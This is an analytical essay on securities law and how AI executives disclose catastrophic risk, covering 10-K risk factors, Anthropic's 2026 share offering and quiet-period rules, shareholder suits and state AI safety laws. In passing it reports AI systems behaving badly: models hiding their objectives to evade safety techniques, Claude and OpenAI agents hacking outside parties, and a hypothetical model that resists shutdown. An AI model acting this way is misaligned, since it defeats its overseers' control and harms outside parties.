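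Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia disclose the same concerns about reputation, liability and security as several hundred other large companies, most of which only use AI. These three help build the technology, so if risk factors reflected how much each company contributes to the danger, theirs should stand out far more than they do.

### How much an omission can prove

A 10-K doesn't reveal what a chief executive believes, because lawyers, accountants and communications staff write most of it and the chief executive approves it. But the chief executive personally certifies that each annual and quarterly report, as far as he knows, contains no untrue statement of material fact and omits nothing needed to keep its statements from misleading. This wording matches the distinction in *Macquarie* between half-truths and pure omissions. Pichai could believe the chance of catastrophe is 10%, leave that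 figure out of the report and truthfully sign the certificate, provided that what Alphabet did write was not misleading without it.

An investor could argue that a company misleads readers when it lists defamation, bias and privacy among the dangers of AI, because they might suppose that it knows of nothing worse. Alphabet guards against this argument by introducing its risks as "including but not limited to" the ones it describes, and Microsoft does so by using the word "including" in the same place. Few judges would treat such a list as complete, and the investor would still have to show that an executive's general opinion about AI was material.

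If a 10-K doesn't mention catastrophic AI risk, readers learn almost nothing about whether the company's executives think the danger is tiny or think about it every day. A warning is only slightly better evidence, because lawyers add warnings for legal protection and a company can include one that its chief executive considers absurd. A change in the text is more informative, because somebody had to decide to make it. That makes Microsoft's admission that its AI has behaved inconsistently with company policy useful, even without details. The company went from describing a possibility to reporting an event, and gained no obvious commercial advantage by doing so.

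Outsiders could learn more from records that companies do not write for investors. The SEC's staff review filings and send companies questions, and the agency later publishes the letters and replies. If the staff asked Alphabet why its 10-K omits dangers that Google DeepMind describes in public, the reply would show whether the company considered those dangers immaterial, thought the 10-K already covered them, or had not compared the filing with DeepMind's statements. Drafts and internal emails would show more, but companies rarely release them unless a court orders it.

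## Speaking and warning during a share offering: Anthropic in 2026

During its first public share offering, Anthropic gave investors the kind of warning that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia leave out of their 10-Ks. In the same months, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Securities law limits a company's public statements most tightly during a first offering, so if it were strong enough to keep AI executives quiet, it should have kept him quiet then.

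### Why publicity can count as an illegal offer

Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits a company from offering shares before it has filed a registration statement, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* explains. Lawyers call a violation gun-jumping. Congress wanted people to decide whether to buy based on a prospectus, which includes accounts and risk factors, rather than on earlier sales talk.

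The Act's definition of an offer includes any attempt to solicit buyers, and the SEC has long applied it to publicity that names no price and asks nobody to buy. In 1958 the backers of a company formed to develop land in Florida issued a press release about its plans before filing anything. Newspapers ran the story, and dealers around the country were soon asking for shares. The SEC ruled that the press release was an illegal offer because it had stirred up demand before buyers could read a prospectus. A magazine interview or a chief executive's essay could break the law in the same way.

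The restrictions loosen in stages. Until a company files publicly, it may not make offers to the general public. After filing, its executives may make oral offers, but written offers must generally take the form of the preliminary prospectus. Sales can begin once the SEC declares the registration statement effective. Dealers must supply buyers with the prospectus for another 25 days, and most companies stay careful until that period ends. "Quiet period" is the informal name for the whole stretch.

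A confidential submission does not count as a filing under Section 5(c). Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October, so it spent almost five months in the strictest stage of the offering while the press constantly discussed its plans.

### What a company may still say

Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a short notice. The notice may give the company's name, the type and amount of securities, the rough timing and the purpose, but it may not name the banks that will sell the shares. Anthropic used this rule on 1 June, in a notice of two short paragraphs that gave neither the number of shares nor the price.

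Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019, lets any company sound out large institutional investors before or after it files a registration statement. Anthropic could rely on this rule for its finance chief's meetings with investors in August and for the circulation of a draft prospectus in September. The antifraud rules still apply to what the company tells these investors, and its statements must not conflict with the registration statement.

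Rule 169 lets a company that does not yet file regular reports keep releasing the factual information it normally gives customers and suppliers. The rule does not cover forecasts or information about the offering, but it usually covers product launches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches.

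Rule 163A is the exception that matters most for Amodei's essay. It protects statements a company makes more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop distributing them during those 30 days. Executives therefore have a fairly clear date until which they can speak freely, although they may not know that date in advance if the filing is delayed.

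### Penalties, and what Google did about *Playboy*

A company normally needs the SEC staff's cooperation for its registration statement to take effect on the day it chooses. If an executive has said too much, the staff can withhold that cooperation until the publicity dies down. Salesforce, a business software company, postponed its offering in 2004 after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, cooperated with a *New York Times* profile during the quiet period. The SEC can also ask a court for an injunction or a fine.

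The largest potential cost is refunding buyers. Under Section 12(a)(1) of the 1933 Act, people who bought shares in an offering that violated Section 5 can return them within a year and recover what they paid, with interest. They need not show that anyone lied or that the publicity influenced them. This protects them if the price falls. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price had dropped to $70 and a court had found a violation, refunding every share would have cost the company about $12.7 billion more than the shares were then worth.

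Google faced this problem in August 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, shortly before the company's offering. Google added the full interview to its prospectus as an appendix, along with a risk factor explaining that it might have to buy back the shares at the original price if a court found the interview illegal. The SEC let the offering go ahead the following week. The shares never fell below the offer price, so buyers had no reason to sue over the interview.

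Adding the remarks to the prospectus lets every buyer read them alongside the accounts and the risks, but it also makes the company liable for them under Section 11's stricter standard. If Anthropic had reprinted Amodei's essay, it would have been liable under that standard for every factual claim in it. An executive who knows this has a reason to wait until after the offering to write essays on any subject.

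### Amodei's essay of 12 September

The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed a week of alarming statements by Anthropic staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned with a public warning. The State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

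Amodei argued that AI was improving faster than companies were learning to control it, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. According to the Hindustan Times, he proposed that Anthropic give outside evaluators the same access to its models as its employees have. He also proposed federal regulation, voluntary cooperation between laboratories under a government waiver from antitrust law, and an international regime that included China.

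The table shows where the essay fell in the offering.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the quiet-period rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft and announces it | No offers to the general public |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay | No offers to the general public |
| Late September | The press reports on a draft prospectus; SEC chairman Paul Atkins comments on it | No offers to the general public |
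| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly | Spoken offers; written offers through the prospectus |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the S-1 | Spoken offers; written offers through the prospectus |
| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range | Spoken offers; written offers through the prospectus |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices the shares | Sales |
| 19 November | Trading begins | Sales; dealers supply prospectuses until mid-December |

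Neither the SEC nor any securities lawyer appears to have publicly called the essay an illegal offer. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, discussed the essay's effect on the offering with the Hindustan Times. His reported remarks covered whether Anthropic would have to amend its confidential draft and whether the market would turn against AI shares, but not gun-jumping.

The essay was arguably an offer. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously powerful. If they are right, a widely read essay about the astonishing speed of AI progress, published weeks before a share sale, could have raised investors' interest in the shares. Anthropic had also published a blog post days after its June submission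 suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's global peers agreed.

The case is weak, though. Calling for an industry to slow down would be an odd way to sell shares in one of its leading companies, and Amodei had been publishing warnings about AI for years, so the essay did not appear to be written for the offering. He also published it 44 days before the public filing, outside the 30-day window in Rule 163A. The rule's protection would depend on whether the essay mentioned the offering and on what Anthropic did to stop distributing it afterwards. Even without that protection, the SEC would have had to argue that a call for regulation was an attempt to sell shares.

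The dates mostly fit a smooth process. Reuters reported in late September that the offering would probably come after the November midterm elections, and it did. But The State of AI had expected the public filing within about three weeks of Hubinger's post, and it came after more than six. The SEC's questions, the essay or ordinary preparation could explain the difference. If Anthropic had filed in early October, the essay would have fallen inside the 30-day window.

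Amodei took more legal risk in October. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a statement about the company's competitive position. He admitted a sacrifice, but he also told investors that Anthropic had been months ahead of its rivals. Every date in October was either within the 30-day window or after the public filing, so Rule 163A could not have protected the remark. The SEC is not known to have reacted to this either.

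The quiet-period rules did affect what Anthropic said about other subjects. For *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist asked the company about its mission, finances and founders' control, and it declined to comment, citing the rules. At about the same time, Amodei was still arguing publicly about safety policy, answering Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, "at length and with substance" according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's posts.

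The same post relays a complaint from Calvin that is more relevant to legal risk than the essay. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outside parties were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and it later walked this back. A reassurance about its own product that a company later has to correct is much closer to what shareholders sue over than a warning that AI is moving too fast.

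SEC Chairman Atkins may loosen the gun-jumping rules. In a speech at Stanford in May 2026, he said he would welcome changes to the rules, which date from a time when companies communicated very differently with employees, customers and investors, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). A week earlier, the SEC had proposed letting many more listed companies communicate as freely as large, established ones can when they sell additional shares, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* describes. Anthropic will probably need to raise more money, so it could benefit if the SEC adopts the proposal.

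### Whether the prospectus discusses the essay

Anthropic discussed the essay's subject in its prospectus but apparently did not reprint the essay, whereas Google had reprinted the interview in its own. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would bring in the outside evaluators on its own but would accept the other measures only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also listed the postponed training run among its risk factors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the September draft, mentions Amodei's call for a slowdown only as background and does not attribute it to the prospectus.

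Outsiders can check how much the essay changed the document by comparing the draft of 1 June with the later ones and looking for passages that Anthropic added after 12 September. A company that submits drafts confidentially must publish all of them at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it presents the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic set its price range 15 days after its public filing. A new passage on slowing down would not prove that the SEC had asked for it. The SEC's letters to Anthropic would settle that, but the agency releases such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which in this case means mid-December at the earliest.

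In September, Atkins told CNBC that he had not seen such a disclosure before. He added that the staff "poses good questions" to draw out what a company needs to disclose, Asianet Newsable reported. He did not criticise Anthropic for including the warning or suggest removing it. His mild response suits the SEC's role, since the staff's job is to check that a warning is complete, however frightening it may be.

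### What Anthropic told buyers

In the best-known sentence of its public S-1, Anthropic wrote that without enough safeguards and oversight advanced AI systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them, or if the systems are replicated or operate with a high degree of autonomy. It also wrote, in a sentence the Los Angeles Times quotes, that sufficiently advanced systems could pose such risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic adds that it cannot assure investors its efforts to reduce these risks will succeed, though a reader could take either sentence to mean that a responsible developer can avoid the danger.

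Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". That phrase matters legally because buyers learn from it that people with inside knowledge have this fear. It would have been harder to leave out after Hubinger's post.

Press accounts and Mowshowitz's close reading mention no probability of catastrophe in the filing. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put his own p(doom) between 10% and 25%. *Omnicare* would have protected a sincere estimate in the prospectus, but a figure would have raised awkward questions about whose estimate it was and what evidence supported it. Anthropic's directors, who sign the registration statement, may not agree on a figure. Leaving the number out did the company no legal harm, since Amodei's estimate was already public.

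Anthropic said more about how a disaster might develop. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could corrupt the work meant to detect them. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, the models have also become better at evading some safety techniques by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.

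A separate passage, reported by the Associated Press, covers disasters that Anthropic does not cause. A serious accident with any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic too. Investors would survive such a disaster, so the risk of one is directly relevant to whether they should hold AI shares.

The passage on insurance also deals with survivable harm. Anthropic warned that for a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover. This information is useful to an investor because if one of Anthropic's models caused $200 billion of damage and insurers covered $5 billion, Anthropic would owe the rest of any judgment. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

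Anthropic described several events that had already happened, as the Alphabet and Facebook cases encourage companies to do. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what AI acting on its own can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also told investors that in June the Commerce Department had imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company had disabled both for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. For shareholders, the episode is stronger evidence than a general warning because it shows that a government can stop the company's newest products at short notice.

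The filing also covers how Anthropic's warnings could hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's position on safety. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but the September draft suggested that the government's opinion of the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners, according to the Reuters report in Mint.

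### Counting the pages

The length of the risk section attracted almost as much attention as its contents. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the unpublished September draft (about 31%) and 93 of the 335 pages in the public S-1 (28%). The small drop means little, because the two totals may not cover the same parts of the document. Other journalists counted the public S-1 at 318 pages or roughly 300. A word count is more reliable, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts the risk factors at about 30% of a 240,000-word filing.

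SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages (14%) in the prospectus for its June listing to risk factors, according to the Hindustan Times. It warned, for example, that its business depended on good relations with American government agencies. Reuters found that few if any companies before Anthropic had suggested their product could lead to human extinction, and Atkins said in September, after SpaceX had listed, that he had not seen a disclosure like Anthropic's. SpaceX therefore probably did not include a similar warning, even though Elon Musk, who controls it, has warned about AI for more than a decade.

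SpaceX's choice is useful evidence because it and Anthropic went through the same process under the same rules within five months, and the SEC let both offerings proceed. Part of the difference comes from their businesses. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so a catastrophe caused by AI is a smaller part of the risk to its shareholders. But SpaceX's lawyers did not have to write about extinction, even though its chief executive was known to fear it, and Anthropic's lawyers were free to do so.

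Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks before going public. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages of risks concern ordinary matters such as retaining staff, obtaining computing power and relying on a few large customers. The few sentences on extinction are better evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes it than the length of the section.

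### What the warning protects, and what it commits Anthropic to

Coffee told the Hindustan Times that once the SEC has signed off on Anthropic's disclosures, those disclosures limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. The protection comes from having told buyers about the danger rather than from the SEC's review, which checks whether a prospectus covers what the rules require but does not vouch for its truth.

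Warning investors about catastrophic risk could protect Anthropic from very large claims. Suppose that in 2027 a Claude agent disables several hospital networks and the shares fall to $40. Under Section 11, people who bought in the offering at $83 could claim up to $43 a share if the prospectus had misled them, or about $42 billion for all 980 million shares. Anthropic would reply that it had warned them that its models could cause serious harm on their own. To win, the buyers would have to find a specific omission that a warning about risks to humanity would not excuse, such as an October 2026 test in which the model attacked a hospital's computers.

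Coffee also said that product liability is a separate matter, though he thought Anthropic had probably disclosed the risk of lawsuits as well. People injured by an AI system never agreed to the prospectus, and they could quote its warnings against the company. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, has said that the company could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". Chakravorti reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

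This is the clearest statement by an AI company that speaking candidly carries legal risk, and it supports part of the argument about why executives stay quiet. But companies list both large and small risks in a prospectus, and this one did not stop Amodei or Anthropic from speaking. The legal risk also seems greater in injury suits than in securities suits. A shareholder would need to find a contradiction in Anthropic's statements. She might compare Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence with what the prospectus says about reducing the risks, but Anthropic's admission that its efforts might fail makes that comparison less damaging.

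Critics object that the warning requires nothing of the company. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic mentions existential risk in the passive voice, without saying who creates it. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's abilities could outpace safety. Chakravorti complains that the filing mentions harm to people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would report, for instance, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

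Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) objects that the company owes the warning only to people buying its shares. Buyers can choose to take the risk in return for a possible profit, but everyone else bears it without a choice.

The critics are right that a risk factor describes what could happen and doesn't promise to prevent it. A company that printed the extinction warning and then abandoned all its safety work would not have contradicted that warning, though it might have contradicted other statements in the filing. If Anthropic told buyers that it would admit outside evaluators when it had already decided not to, they could sue it for misrepresenting its plans. Its duty to the public as a public benefit corporation is hard to enforce, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it, and in a listed company they must hold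 at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

Coffee's view is compatible with this criticism. A general warning protects Anthropic against buyers because it informs them, and it burdens the company little because it does not restrict what the company may do next. The second point is the important one for explaining why executives stay quiet. Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, which also advised Google on its 2004 offering, left the mention of extinction in an $81 billion offering. They would have fought to keep it out if they had feared that any such mention would create liability. Buyers took all 980 million shares, and the price rose on the first day of trading.

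### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI no longer planned to go public in 2026, citing safety. OpenAI had submitted its own confidential draft in June, so he too was in a quiet period. Announcing a delay is unlikely to count as soliciting buyers, and even Rule 135 lets a company discuss timing. His remark is a further sign that the rules leave room to talk about safety.

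The Hindustan Times doubted that safety had changed OpenAI's plans, since the company had previously indicated that it was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027. The article treated Altman's remark as partly a dig at Anthropic, which was about to list. Some of Anthropic's investors took the opposite view of the timing. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round, posted that "the market knows how to price risk".

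If Altman meant what he said, he thought a company should not sell shares to the public while it faced urgent safety decisions. A newly listed company has to explain a paused training run or a withdrawn model to many more shareholders, and its share price reacts within minutes. That is a reason to keep such decisions away from the stock market even if neither the law nor investors would punish a warning. Amodei faced the same difficulty and went ahead with the offering after disclosing a training delay to buyers.

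The postponement also delays disclosure. OpenAI does not have to publish any risk factors until 15 days before its road show, and its listing is planned for the first half of 2027. The public will have to wait until then to see whether its filing repeats Anthropic's sentence about humanity.

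## Lawsuits and enforcement over what companies say about AI

Shareholders have filed dozens of lawsuits over what companies said about AI, usually alleging that the company promised too much or hid a problem. Few of these cases concern catastrophic risk, but they show which statements lead to lawsuits and how judges treat those statements.

### How many suits, and over what

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities cases with Stanford Law School, produces the most widely quoted count. Its *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) lists 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The figure of 14 that Cooley used for the first three quarters of 2025 fits this series. Cornerstone counts a suit if the company develops AI models, makes products for AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business, and if investors complain about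 AI or about undisclosed risks of using it. Kevin LaCroix, who writes a blog on corporate liability, had counted 24 such suits in 2026 by the end of September, according to The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

Other counts use different definitions. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by CRA, another consulting firm, covers any class action in which investors challenge a statement related to AI, even if most of the complaint is about something else. CRA found 9 suits in 2023, 23 in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 7 in the first quarter of 2026. Its list includes a suit against Sema4, a health-testing company. Shah, Riper and Nasta dropped that suit from their count in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* because they found no specific allegation about AI in it. Filings rose sharply in 2024 in all of these counts.

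Shah and colleagues sorted 51 suits into three groups. The table compares their results with the closest categories in CRA's larger sample. A suit can fall into more than one category.

| Allegation | Example | Shah and colleagues (51 suits, 2020–2025) | CRA (87 suits, 2021–March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | Apple allegedly advertised a smarter Siri before it had a working version | 33 | 37 |
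| Undisclosed risk | The Trade Desk allegedly hid problems in rolling out its AI advertising platform | 18 | 24 |
| Failed algorithm | Upstart's lending model allegedly mispriced loans when interest rates rose | 6 | 25, including other limitations of AI |

CRA's largest category, with 67 suits, covers claims about how well AI products would sell or perform commercially. Neither study has a category for suits over excessive warnings. Investors who sue over an undisclosed risk argue that the company warned them too little. Some also argue, as in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, that the company described a problem as hypothetical after it had occurred.

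In May 2026 the federal appeals court in New York limited that argument. Investors had accused the clothing company Gap of warning that it might misjudge demand when it already had. The judges held that such a warning is not misleading merely because the risk has already occurred in some form, and that no reasonable investor would take it to mean that a clothing retailer had never misjudged demand. They distinguished "ubiquitous risks in the industry" from "discrete, context-dependent, or event-driven risks", as quoted by Cornerstone Research. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers is closer to an event-driven risk, so the ruling does little to protect the laboratories in lawsuits over serious incidents.

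### What happens to the suits

Judges have thrown out many of these cases. In all nine major rulings between 2023 and mid-2025, they dismissed at least some of the investors' claims, according to an analysis that Shah and colleagues cite. In March 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a suit against the AI company iLearningEngines. CRA reports that a month later the Justice Department indicted the company's chief executive and finance chief for allegedly defrauding investors and banks. Investors may struggle to plead a civil case even when prosecutors bring criminal charges.

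Lawyers disagree about whether AI suits do better than others. Three lawyers who represent shareholders write in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026) that AI cases settle more often and are dismissed less often. According to the Legal 500, too few cases have been resolved to support either view. The median payment in the eight settlements that Shah and colleagues identified was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally.

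The largest of those settlements, at $189 million, involved TuSimple, a self-driving truck company whose investors accused it of overstating its commitment to safety. Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, asked a court in April 2026 to approve a $15 million settlement. It had claimed that its scanners could "reliably detect" weapons, but investors alleged that they missed some knives and small pistols, according to DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025). A company makes the same kind of claim when it says its safeguards prevent dangerous uses of a model.

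Insurers usually pay much of a settlement, so an executive rarely loses her own money. But a suit can take years, and she may have to hand over her emails.

### What the SEC has punished

The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their data in AI models to choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". They settled without admitting or denying the findings, and paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively. In January 2025 the agency acted against a listed company, Presto Automation, which had said its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, although people were still handling most orders. Presto paid no fine.

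The SEC brought no case focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In August it settled with GenesisAI, a startup that allegedly invented a customer waiting list for its marketplace of AI models. The former chief executive agreed to repay $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty. In September the agency sued the operators of two supposed AI trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which it described as confidence scams.

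In each of these cases the agency accused the defendants of making their business sound better than it was. An AI executive who says her technology might kill people is not making that kind of claim.

### Has anyone sued over a warning?

No one appears to have brought a securities claim because an AI executive warned too much. Two news searches covering the period since mid-September 2026, when AI shares fell after Amodei's essay, found no such claim in their first ten to twenty results, and a general web search found none either. The searches did not cover court dockets, so there could be a case the press did not report. Investors have two years after discovering a fraud to sue over it, so a claim over the September fall could still be filed.

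Shareholders did file other suits that autumn. By early October, Alphabet investors had sued over the launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro, alleging that executives promised a June release while training results were disappointing (Levine (2026), *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay*). In November, a shareholder filed a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, accusing Alphabet's directors of ignoring red flags about training AI on creative works and voiceprints without permission (Eslinger (2026), *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Intel's shareholders sued after the shares fell 29%, alleging that the company had failed to disclose a business slowdown (Claims Journal (2026), *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge*).

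Pessimistic statements can break the law if they are false. In March 2026 a jury found Musk liable for false or misleading statements he made about the number of fake accounts on Twitter while he was buying the company. The plaintiffs had sold their shares and said his remarks had pushed the price down. An AI executive who exaggerated the danger to buy shares cheaply could face a similar claim, but one who sincerely believed her estimate would not.

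Plaintiffs have also used AI executives' warnings against their companies under unfair competition law. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more capable AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices and seeks an order, not damages. The groups treat the companies' warnings as admissions. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they cite Musk's 2023 remark that AI could destroy civilisation and Anthropic's statement about insurance, which the company had filed with the SEC two days before the complaint.

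A general counsel could reasonably cite that case as a reason to say less. But the groups also sued Google, even though its parent's 10-K gives investors no general warning about catastrophe, and they rely heavily on incidents in which AI agents got out of control.

### How a warning could expose an earlier reassurance

The legal fear is most plausible for an executive who has reassured investors in the past. Suppose her company is worth $1.5 trillion.

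1. For a year, she tells investors that the company has the dangers of its AI under control.
2. In an interview, she says that she has long put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.
3. The shares fall 8% that day, and the company loses $120 billion in value.
4. A law firm sues on behalf of everyone who bought during that year and still held shares on the morning of the interview. It argues that her reassurances kept the price too high and that the interview was the corrective disclosure, the news that revealed the truth.
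5. The firm quotes her words "have long" as proof that she did not believe her reassurances when she gave them.

If an executive's interview about catastrophic risk prompted a shareholder suit, the interview would also be the suit's best evidence. The law firm could sue without expecting to win at trial, because it only has to survive a motion to dismiss, after which the company may prefer to settle.

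The investors would have a hard time surviving that motion. They must identify an earlier statement that was false, and judges often dismiss remarks such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery. She could also sincerely believe that AI in general might cause a catastrophe and still believe that her own company's products are under control. The claim would be much stronger if she had said, "I see no serious chance of disaster", because her later remark would directly contradict that.

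The investors must also show that she knew the truth at the time or was reckless about it. Under the 1995 Act that created the safe harbor, they have to plead specific facts that make fraud at least as likely as an innocent explanation. They usually can't demand her emails until a judge refuses to dismiss the case. If she had not said "have long", she could argue that she changed her mind, perhaps after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

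The interview must then correct the earlier statement, not merely alarm people. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court said that when the earlier statement was generic and the later news specific, a price drop is weaker evidence that the statement had affected the price. A general reassurance about safety followed by news of one failed test might have that problem. A forecast about the whole industry has the opposite problem of being too general, because it reveals little about the company's own conduct.

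Finally, the investors must separate her effect on the price from other causes. If AI shares fell 5% overall that day, only 3 of the 8 points, or $45 billion, would be specific to her company. If members of the class held a quarter of the shares, their claim would be at most about $11 billion. Part of that loss might come from fear of new regulation rather than from a past falsehood. In July 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let Boeing's investors proceed as a class because their expert had not explained how to calculate the inflation in the share price on any given day, according to Cornerstone Research.

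These hurdles make most versions of the claim weak, but $11 billion is still enough to interest a law firm. The Legal 500 reports that AI cases accounted for about 8% of filings in 2025 and 57% of the investor losses that Cornerstone Research measures, because many of the defendants were very large. Executives at Alphabet or Microsoft therefore have more reason to fear a suit than the dismissal rate alone suggests.

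### Does speaking early help?

Plaintiffs would have a much weaker case against an executive who has given the same 10% estimate of catastrophic risk for years. They would struggle to find a reassuring statement to mark the start of the class period. Repeating the estimate would tell investors nothing new, so it would be hard to blame a later fall in the share price on the statement.

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit in which investors accused Tesla and Musk of overstating the safety and progress of the company's self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. Tesla had warned that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, and the judges held that these warnings weakened any inference that Musk had missed his deadlines through fraud, according to Cooley. The warnings concerned technical difficulty, so the ruling applies to warnings about danger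 only by analogy.

Consistent warnings about AI don't excuse a false claim about a product or a past event. If Amodei, who has long given a high estimate of the danger, told investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, his reputation for candour would not protect him. An executive's frankness also doesn't excuse colleagues who tell customers that nothing can go wrong.

The longer an executive keeps reassuring investors against her own beliefs, the greater her legal risk, because everyone who buys after a new reassurance can join the class action. Once she stops, the risk gradually expires, since investors must generally sue within two years of discovering the facts and within five years of the false statement. An executive who has simply kept silent has made no false statements to be sued over, so she can start speaking frankly with little fear of this kind of suit.

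Companies seem to have drawn a similar lesson about AI in general. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hype Dials Down as Public Company Shareholder Suits Persist* (2026) reported that they were becoming more cautious about what they said AI could do for them. Jeffrey Golan, a lawyer for shareholders, thought they had probably also been writing broader warnings.

### State safety reports as a check on filings

State laws now discourage companies from understating the danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. The law counts harms far smaller than extinction as catastrophic, such as an incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It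 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The ban covers statements outside reports to the state, so a false reassurance in a 10-K might break California law too. It also applies to private companies, including OpenAI. But it covers only risk from a developer's own models, so an executive's p(doom) for AI as a whole would probably fall outside it.

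From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law prohibits materially false or misleading submissions. Connecticut's SB 5 requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Cooley points out that, if a disaster later sank the share price, investors could use those summaries to argue that executives had known their public descriptions of the risk were false.

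This is a serious problem for any executive who plans to reassure the public about risks that worry her in private, because it helps a plaintiff prove what she knew, which is the hardest part of the case. If her directors receive four reports a year about a model that resists shutdown, she can hardly claim she had never heard of the problem.

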